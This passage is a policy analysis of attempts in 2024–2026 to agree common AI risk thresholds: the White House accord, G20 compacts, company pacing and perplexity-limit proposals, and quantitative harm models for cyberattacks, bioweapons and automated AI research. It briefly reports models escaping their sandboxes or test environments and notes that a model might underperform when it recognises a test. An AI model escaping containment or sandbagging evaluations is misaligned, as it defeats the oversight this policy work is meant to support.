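The most detailed recent promise is between one government and companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, were not among the six.

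*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

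The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms similarly. The signatories left open the possibility of governments later turning the measures into law.

The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they set.

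| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| In-house minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of compliance by independent board members (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

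The companies did not agree on a date by which the auditors must finish their work. The last promise is also weaker than the others because each company "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord and the deadlines concern processes, and neither Mascellino's account nor the White House's wording includes a capability level. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, but doesn't specify how much help with a weapon would be too much. The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" means that each company can write its own, so the minimum can differ between companies.

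The closest thing to a red line is the companies' promise to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments, so the signatories had recent cases in mind. They would still need to decide what counts as a breach. Suppose an agent under test probes a server on the open internet and fails to get in. One company might record this as a breach, while another might count only successful intrusions. Auditors at both could truthfully report that the controls worked as designed. Financial auditors can compare companies because they check accounts against shared accounting rules, but AI auditors don't yet have equivalent rules.

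The administration may have a more specific rule that it keeps secret. In August 2026 it finalised a separate voluntary framework under which companies let the government preview powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Goryachev (2026) wrote in a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that the testing period lasts up to 30 days and that the threshold is classified, but he is the only source for the classification. The framework was still not public in early September, when advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

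If Goryachev is right, the American government has settled on a threshold after all, and anyone who judged its position by published texts would be mistaken. But a secret threshold can do little to help countries agree. Korea could copy 10²⁶ from American law because the number was public.

### Two compacts for the G20

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and Britain takes over in 2027 with very different plans. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported on 1 September that American officials intended to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. A day later, the G20 published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

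Burnham wants a compact about safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that he would present Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave the first details, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes that G20 members will agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

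- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

These are principles, despite the talk of a line in the sand. They resemble the themes that researchers counted in guidelines years earlier, especially transparency and accountability. The independent checks are the most concrete part. Burnham suggested to a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the companies, but he did not say what result would count as failing a check.

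The same session showed that the second guardrail leaves much undecided. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne, a member of the committee, raised Anthropic's recent redaction of an evaluator's evidence and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that people at leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed, which is not quite the same as accepting a rule. An instruction to be open does not determine whether a company may withhold its forecasts to protect them from competitors.

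Burnham defended starting with principles on the grounds that "then we are all talking the same language". He described the four guardrails as the beginning of a conversation, prompted partly by a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. If these include tests and levels, Britain will have gone further than any of the summits since Seoul. There is reason for doubt, because the government had struggled to agree internally on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

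### Which choices each text settled

None of these texts settled all five of the choices behind a threshold.

| Text | Measure | Level | Procedure | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Partly: capabilities that could cause severe harm | No | Plan for shared testing guidelines | No | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Paris, 2025, and New Delhi, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
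| Beijing scientists, 2024 | Capabilities and behaviours | In words only | Developers must prove safety, method open | No | Prohibition |
| Global Call, 2025 | Examples only | No | Left to governments | Governments | Prohibition, with enforcement |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | One use of AI | None allowed | No | No | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No, only areas to monitor | Left to each company | Outside audits without a common test | Companies, with auditors and boards checking | Fix the problems found |
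| British guardrails, 2026 | No | No | Independent checks without a test so far | No | Ability to step in |

Governments have made the most progress on procedure, which lets them require checks without first agreeing on what result would be unacceptable. The accord's signatories will have auditors before they have a common standard for the audits.

### Why the numbers are missing

Disagreement about values explains little if it means disagreement about which outcomes are terrible. Governments as different as Saudi Arabia's and Germany's agreed in Seoul that helping non-state groups with biological weapons would be a severe risk, and Washington and Beijing agreed about nuclear launches. The more serious disagreement is over how much growth or convenience to give up to reduce risk, which Vance's complaint about precaution made public. Britain's internal arguments suggest that this disagreement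 also exists within governments.

National competition better explains American behaviour since January 2025. Hits Radio describes the White House as wary of any measure that could make American firms lose ground to Chinese ones. A common threshold would have that effect if it delayed an American release and Chinese companies ignored it. Competition could also explain why the government accepts audits, which burden its companies little, but opposes international bodies that might one day tell them to stop.

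But competition does not explain the first eight months. The Biden administration joined the Seoul statement, hosted the network of safety institutes and remained in office until three weeks before the Paris summit. The other 26 countries and the EU could also have published a proposal without the United States. They might have thought this pointless because most leading developers are American or Chinese, but the EU imposes its own threshold on any company that sells there.

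The lack of an accepted measurement fits the evidence from that early period well. In the summer of 2024, there was no established level of biological uplift for ministers to adopt as a threshold. The Seoul ministers wrote that they needed more data and better science, and the institutes' first joint exercise was about getting basic tests to work. Two years later, companies were still unsure whether their models had crossed a threshold, even though they had far more access to those models than governments did.

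This explanation is incomplete because governments could already count compute. Europe and the United States had both chosen compute triggers by the end of 2023. If measurement had been the only obstacle, ministers could have started with a shared compute trigger for reporting and left dangerous capabilities for later, but the Seoul statement does not mention compute. A lack of interest can also cause measurement problems, because a government that doesn't want a threshold has less reason to pay for the tests.

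The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. Ministers in 2024 promised something that nobody yet knew how to measure, and by the time the institutes had begun to practise measuring it, the United States no longer wanted common thresholds. Better tests would help, but governments would still disagree about how much risk to accept. They arrived in Montreal wanting anything from a freeze on CFCs to a 95 per cent cut, even though CFCs were easy to measure.

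The timing of the leaked Paris draft doesn't settle whether Trump's return to office led the drafters to leave out thresholds. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, the draft of 30 January 2025 barely mentioned AI risks, and American officials were already unlikely to sign. The omission came before the American refusal, so the refusal did not directly cause it. But Trump had taken office ten days earlier, and the drafters may have been trying to persuade his government to sign. They may equally have been following the French hosts' preference for discussing jobs, investment and the environment. Drafts from the autumn of 2024 would help distinguish these explanations, because if they had already dropped thresholds before the American election, Trump would be a less likely cause.

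This history shows that a joint promise was not enough to produce a common threshold, but not how often such promises succeed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that promises like Seoul's lead to a common threshold within about two and a half years 10 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. One failure raises the probability that the 10 per cent rate is right from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, and they have now had about that long since Seoul.

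## Companies' proposals for a limit that all would share

AI companies are in some ways better placed than governments to set a common threshold. They can test models before anyone else sees them, and only a handful of companies would have to agree. In 2025 the leading American developers compared their existing thresholds. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits for the whole industry.

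### What the Frontier Model Forum recorded

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological weapons reported that all six used slight variations of the same threshold. A model reaches it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

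The forum left each developer to judge how much help was "significant". It also did not settle which baseline to use or which mix of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

Writing down a consensus did not stop some members from later changing even the wording they shared. In May 2025, Anthropic compared help under its lower threshold with the online resources of 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. The current version of that threshold has no stated baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold at the time concerned a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, and four months later the company rewrote it in terms of additional expected harm. Both companies may have had good reasons for these changes.

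A second report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), named three areas where consensus was emerging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, including AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covered at least two of them.

The forum also explained that companies typically use two thresholds in sequence. They use the first to judge whether a model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards, and the second to judge whether the model is acceptable with those safeguards in place. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent crosses the first. Whether the company may release it depends on how often people can get past its filters and how much remaining risk the company accepts.

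Members had no common answer to that last question. Measuring risk against a fixed historical standard may leave a careful company behind rivals with weaker safeguards, while measuring only marginal risk exposes members to the gradual build-up that the forum calls "risk creep". The amount of damage considered catastrophic also varied. The forum gave tens of billions of dollars as an example, while OpenAI had chosen hundreds of billions two months earlier.

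### Agreeing to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among them. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. They did so after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity.

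Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators offices, badges, laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted the companies and democratic governments to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third part of his plan was coordination with China.

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, but said his company did not need to wait for a law or for an exemption from antitrust rules, which can forbid competitors to coordinate. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had also raised with his staff the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though consensus might be hard to reach.

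"Slowing down" could therefore mean admitting observers, limiting the rate of progress or stopping for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised only to admit observers, which doesn't in itself delay anything. Two months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco on pacing AI, and complained that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice.

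Amodei ranked the agreements he thought governments could reach. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He therefore expected a red line to be easier to agree on than a threshold.

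### A waiting period between models

Amodei published his next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, about three weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. The proposal outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

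A waiting period limits how fast models improve, but not how capable they eventually become. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of models and must wait 75 days before starting the next. It would produce about 1.9 generations a year instead of three. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce 12 generations a year without the wait but only about 3.5 with it. The rule would have the greatest effect when AI research was moving fastest, which is when Amodei is most worried about losing control.

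The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A company could also make fewer but larger jumps in capability. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a much stronger model, which is at least as hard as the judgements companies already make about their own thresholds.

Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

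### A limit based on text prediction

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had already proposed a different kind of limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. He regards this ability as the main source of a model's intelligence, and thinks other training methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

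A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

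OpenAI tested 13 of its models on text from its codebase that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

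Pachocki asked developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", but did not say where it should be. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when models score between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he did not propose this range as the limit. He does not know what those capabilities will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them.

Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross the limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Companies would then agree on the next limit and the next milestone. He also wants shared rules for evaluating such models and for challenging the arguments that they are safe.

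Companies may have little time to agree on a shared limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, scores would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the slower rate, these drops would take roughly three to four years. The recent trend is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its measurement method produced the sudden change.

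One advantage of a limit on prediction over the compute triggers in national laws is that a company could not escape it by training equally good predictors with less computing power.

### Comparing scores between companies

The same score can mean different things at different companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. An invented example shows the problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
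|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Loss per word | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Model B looks better per token, but it has to predict more tokens per word, and model A is the better predictor per word. With a limit of 0.65 per token, B's developer would have to stop while A's developer could continue, even though A is better at the ability the limit is supposed to measure.

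Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected on these grounds within hours of Pachocki's post. He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting the scores would not be hard. Manheim accepted that Pachocki's wording allowed an adjustment, but thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule was unfair to them.

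The adjustment is easy, as the table shows, but companies would also need to use the same test text. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure their models on their own code, so Kaplan compared only how quickly the two companies' scores were falling. A common text would have to stay out of every company's training data, or models could do well because they had already seen it. An outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the tests.

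### What a prediction limit would miss

Even if scores were comparable, perplexity would measure only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks. Pachocki himself notes that step-by-step reasoning can make a model far more useful without improving its perplexity.

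oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The last column applies a hypothetical limit of 0.90.

| Model | Loss per token (approximate) | Score on a capability index | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

This limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same weakness. Their losses were almost identical, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

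In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would apply to them, especially once a limit had given companies a reason to concentrate on other methods.

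Kaplan thinks that shift would be dangerous in itself, because a limit on text prediction would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He also warns that developers could change the score by altering how they train or test a model. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, similarly argued that a company could make its perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

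Kaplan instead proposed tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that Anthropic worries about, but the company and its evaluators had struggled all year to measure the third.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that doesn't require measuring models. Companies would log how they use their chips and limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They believe that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors would still need a rule for work that could help with both safety and capability, such as teaching a model to find security flaws.

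### Limits relative to people

OpenAI made a broader proposal on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". By superintelligence they mean AI far smarter than its creators. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

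Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. The proposal did not specify a number, a timetable or an enforcer. OpenAI had earlier called for an international body able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, but the new proposal did not assign enforcement to such a body.

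The comparison with people is hard to turn into a test. A model could prove theorems that no mathematician can and still be worse than a warehouse worker at packing boxes, so evaluators would need to decide which abilities count. They would also need to decide whether the people in the comparison can use AI. If so, the limit would rise with every new model that people learned to use well, which is a version of the moving baseline that the Frontier Model Forum had warned about.

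### How far the proposals go

The table applies the five choices behind a threshold to the forum's consensus and to the three proposals from company leaders.

| Proposal | Measure | Level | Procedure | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Help to non-experts with biological weapons | "Significant", left to each company | Several kinds of evidence, with no set combination | Each company | More assessment or safeguards |
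| Amodei | Size of the improvement over earlier models | "Much stronger", with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Audits, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Government | Delay before the model helps build the next, and power to block training |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | Not set | Shared evaluation rules, still to be written | Developers jointly | No crossing until monitoring reaches a milestone |
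| OpenAI, 30 November | Capability relative to people | Not set | Proof that safeguards work | Not named | No further step until the proof exists |

Within eleven weeks of the September agreement, its supporters had proposed three different measures, two of them from the same company. The leaders' shared wish to slow down was a reason to expect proposals of some kind, but it was not enough to predict which measures they would use.

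Companies made more progress on sharing data. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they would show competitors where the company stood, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's twelve days later. Companies rarely share such figures, so the exchange is some evidence that a common aim can help rivals start to bargain. Google had not published its scores by 30 November, when Mowshowitz called on it to do so, and Kaplan's charts four days later covered only Anthropic and OpenAI. Hassabis had supported slowing down, but that did not mean he accepted any of these limits.

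### What each company paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have also each paused different things on their own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. It did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was running it.

This pause covered training and did not stop OpenAI from releasing models such as GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched by 11 September. The company had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but Siddiqui attributes that to a shortage of computing power.

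*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This protects the public from misuse of those models, but a pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally. Amodei's waiting period is meant to delay internal use.

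Whether a "pause" covers training or releases matters for any future agreement, because each company would probably prefer the version that restricts it less at the time. A company with a finished model could accept a pause on training and still release the model, while one in the middle of a training run could continue it under a pause that covered only releases.

### Whether shared limits protect the leaders

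David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He was accusing large companies of wanting rules that keep smaller competitors out. The requirements for audits and evaluators could have this effect. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as some state laws already do.

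A capability limit works differently because it stops the leaders first. Suppose the limit is a perplexity of 0.70, and on the same measure the leader scores 0.72 and a start-up scores 0.85. The leader can improve only slightly before it has to stop. The start-up can then catch up but not overtake it, and the leader keeps its customers in the meantime. If companies need a new monitoring method to go beyond the limit, the company with the most safety researchers may find one first.

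The companies' main answer is that competition prevents any of them from holding back alone. Amodei argues that the leading company has the most influence over the others, so one that fell behind would be less able to improve their conduct. In an invented example, five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year if they race and a 0.5 per cent chance if they hold back, and the risks are independent. If all five race, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one holds back, it falls to 8.2 per cent, and if all five do, to 2.5 per cent. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk far less than a common limit would, but it still helps unless its rivals respond by taking more risks.

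Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The pauses also show that a company can sometimes bear a short delay alone. But some critics think safety requires a delay of years, which would be much harder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wrote that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so even a limit that every American company accepted would probably not be enough without an agreement between the two countries.

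## Attempts to calculate a common threshold

Pachocki and OpenAI's leaders both proposed limits without saying where they should be set. In principle, parties that want AI to be safe, agree on how much harm they would tolerate and use the same evidence should calculate the same threshold, without having to bargain over it. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to find common floors for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, using this kind of calculation for the first two.

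### Working back from tolerated harm

The basic quantity is expected harm, the average amount of harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 20,000 times a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A model that raised the success rate to 7 per cent would add $400 million. A government that would tolerate at most $400 million of added harm can work backwards from that figure and require safeguards before a model pushes the success rate above 7 per cent. If the model also led to 5,000 more attempts a year, the limit would fall to 5.6 per cent.

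Koessler and colleagues recommend working backward from an acceptable level of risk. A company or regulator decides how likely and how large a harm it will accept, then maps the ways in which a model could cause that harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Because the method can express different dangers in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, it helps a company avoid accidentally accepting far more risk from one danger than from another. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the calculation to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

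Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate in the opposite direction, from a model's abilities to the resulting harm. They choose representative scenarios, break each into the parts of the formula and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators of what a model can do, such as test scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each number. The experts give a most likely value and a range, and a computer samples repeatedly from these ranges to show how uncertain the total is. For example, evaluators might conclude with 90 per cent confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level. A regulator could repeat the exercise for different scores to find the one at which estimated harm reaches the regulator's limit. The method can therefore supply the estimates needed for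 the backward calculation.

Neither method supplies the tolerated level of harm, and, as Stelling and colleagues found, companies rarely define it clearly either.

### A floor for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should begin once a model completes the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The first models to complete it were GPT-5.5, in two of ten runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, in six of ten. Both would have crossed this threshold in April 2026. OpenAI had its own cyber threshold, but Anthropic had none. Anterola and colleagues also suggest higher thresholds for models that can find software flaws by themselves or break into well-defended systems.

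Evaluators would have to fix the number of runs as well as the token allowance. The rule takes effect when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. With the statistical method Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success is enough. A model that completes the test 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Two laboratories with equally capable models could easily get different verdicts if one did more runs.

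Anterola and colleagues also estimated how much harm a model like Mythos Preview could do if anyone could use it. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided this among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many attempts the model would add and how often these would succeed. For one kind of attack on large companies, they assumed 5,000 additional attempts a year, a 60 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $12 billion a year. The added harm from all ten kinds came to $67.9 billion a year.

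They compared this total with $1 billion, the property-damage figure in the Californian and New York definitions of catastrophe. Since 1/67.9 is about 0.015, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. The table shows their estimates for different kinds of access and different costs of cybercrime before the model's effect.

| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1,000 billion |
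|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with weights free to download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

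Most of the inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own illustrative estimates. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion, and they cite no source for the percentages by which filters or vetting reduce exposure. The favourable result for vetted customers depends heavily on those percentages. They take the 60 per cent success rate from Mythos Preview's six complete runs, but multiplying their estimated chances for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4 per cent, and they do not resolve the difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

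The comparison with $1 billion is also mismatched because the state laws' figure applies to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total across many incidents. About 73 per cent of that total comes from common crimes such as phishing, and no single one of these crimes would come near $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the legal figure only as a rough reference.

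They also assume that AI does not help defenders. If defensive AI prevented half the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Public access would still be far above the reference, which is the conclusion they are most confident in.

However, Anterola and colleagues did not derive the floor from the dollar calculation. They justify it by the visible change from no complete runs to some, and write that it would stand even if the harm figures changed. By the dollar calculation, a model that never completed the test would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, so working back from $1 billion would have given a threshold far below the first complete run. Two companies could adopt the floor without agreeing on how much harm is tolerable. This makes it more practical, but it isn't an example of deriving a threshold from a shared tolerance.

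An estimate near $1 billion would also be very hard to check against experience. Murray and colleagues favour numbers partly because a prediction that damage will rise tenfold can be seen to be wrong. But $1 billion is only 0.2 per cent of $500 billion, and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1,000 billion, so nobody could tell from yearly losses whether a model had added $0.5 billion or $2 billion.

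### No floor for biology

Companies' wording was most similar on biological help to novices, but Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor there. They found no test that was still hard enough to distinguish between new models, had been validated by several organisations and covered the whole task. On one test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent, but these scores don't show that a novice could carry out a complete project with a model's help.

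Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring the whole task. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the rise and the later dip may both be noise. A model might also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

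Researchers can compare a cyber model with reported breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there are also almost no real cases to check an estimate against. All three terms of the formula therefore depend on expert judgement. More careful interviews could clarify the experts' reasoning and show how far they disagree, but could not confirm that they were right.

Anterola and colleagues describe the floor they want to set once better estimates exist. It would take effect if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, a model had, for example, more than doubled the chance of success, with the gain concentrated in the stages that are now hardest. A company using this rule would act at a 10 per cent chance of such an increase, whereas one using the median would wait until the chance was 50 per cent. Evidence cannot settle which percentile to use, because the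 choice depends on how much worse it is to act too late than too early.

### Five times faster for three months

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed that the threshold is crossed when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They did not calculate harm, because nobody has experienced the danger, and instead looked for a rule that fitted the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

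The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's wording mentions progress "substantially accelerating", which fits almost any number. Anthropic's criterion is a doubling, so Anterola and colleagues had to explain how twofold and fivefold could be compatible. They compared the extra progress beyond the normal trend:

- Twice the normal pace for a year gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of progress.
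- Five times the normal pace for three months gives (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 extra year of progress.

The arithmetic is right, but the match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as exactly three. If it meant six months, OpenAI's condition would imply two extra years. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's baseline, the normal pace in 2024, equals Anthropic's.

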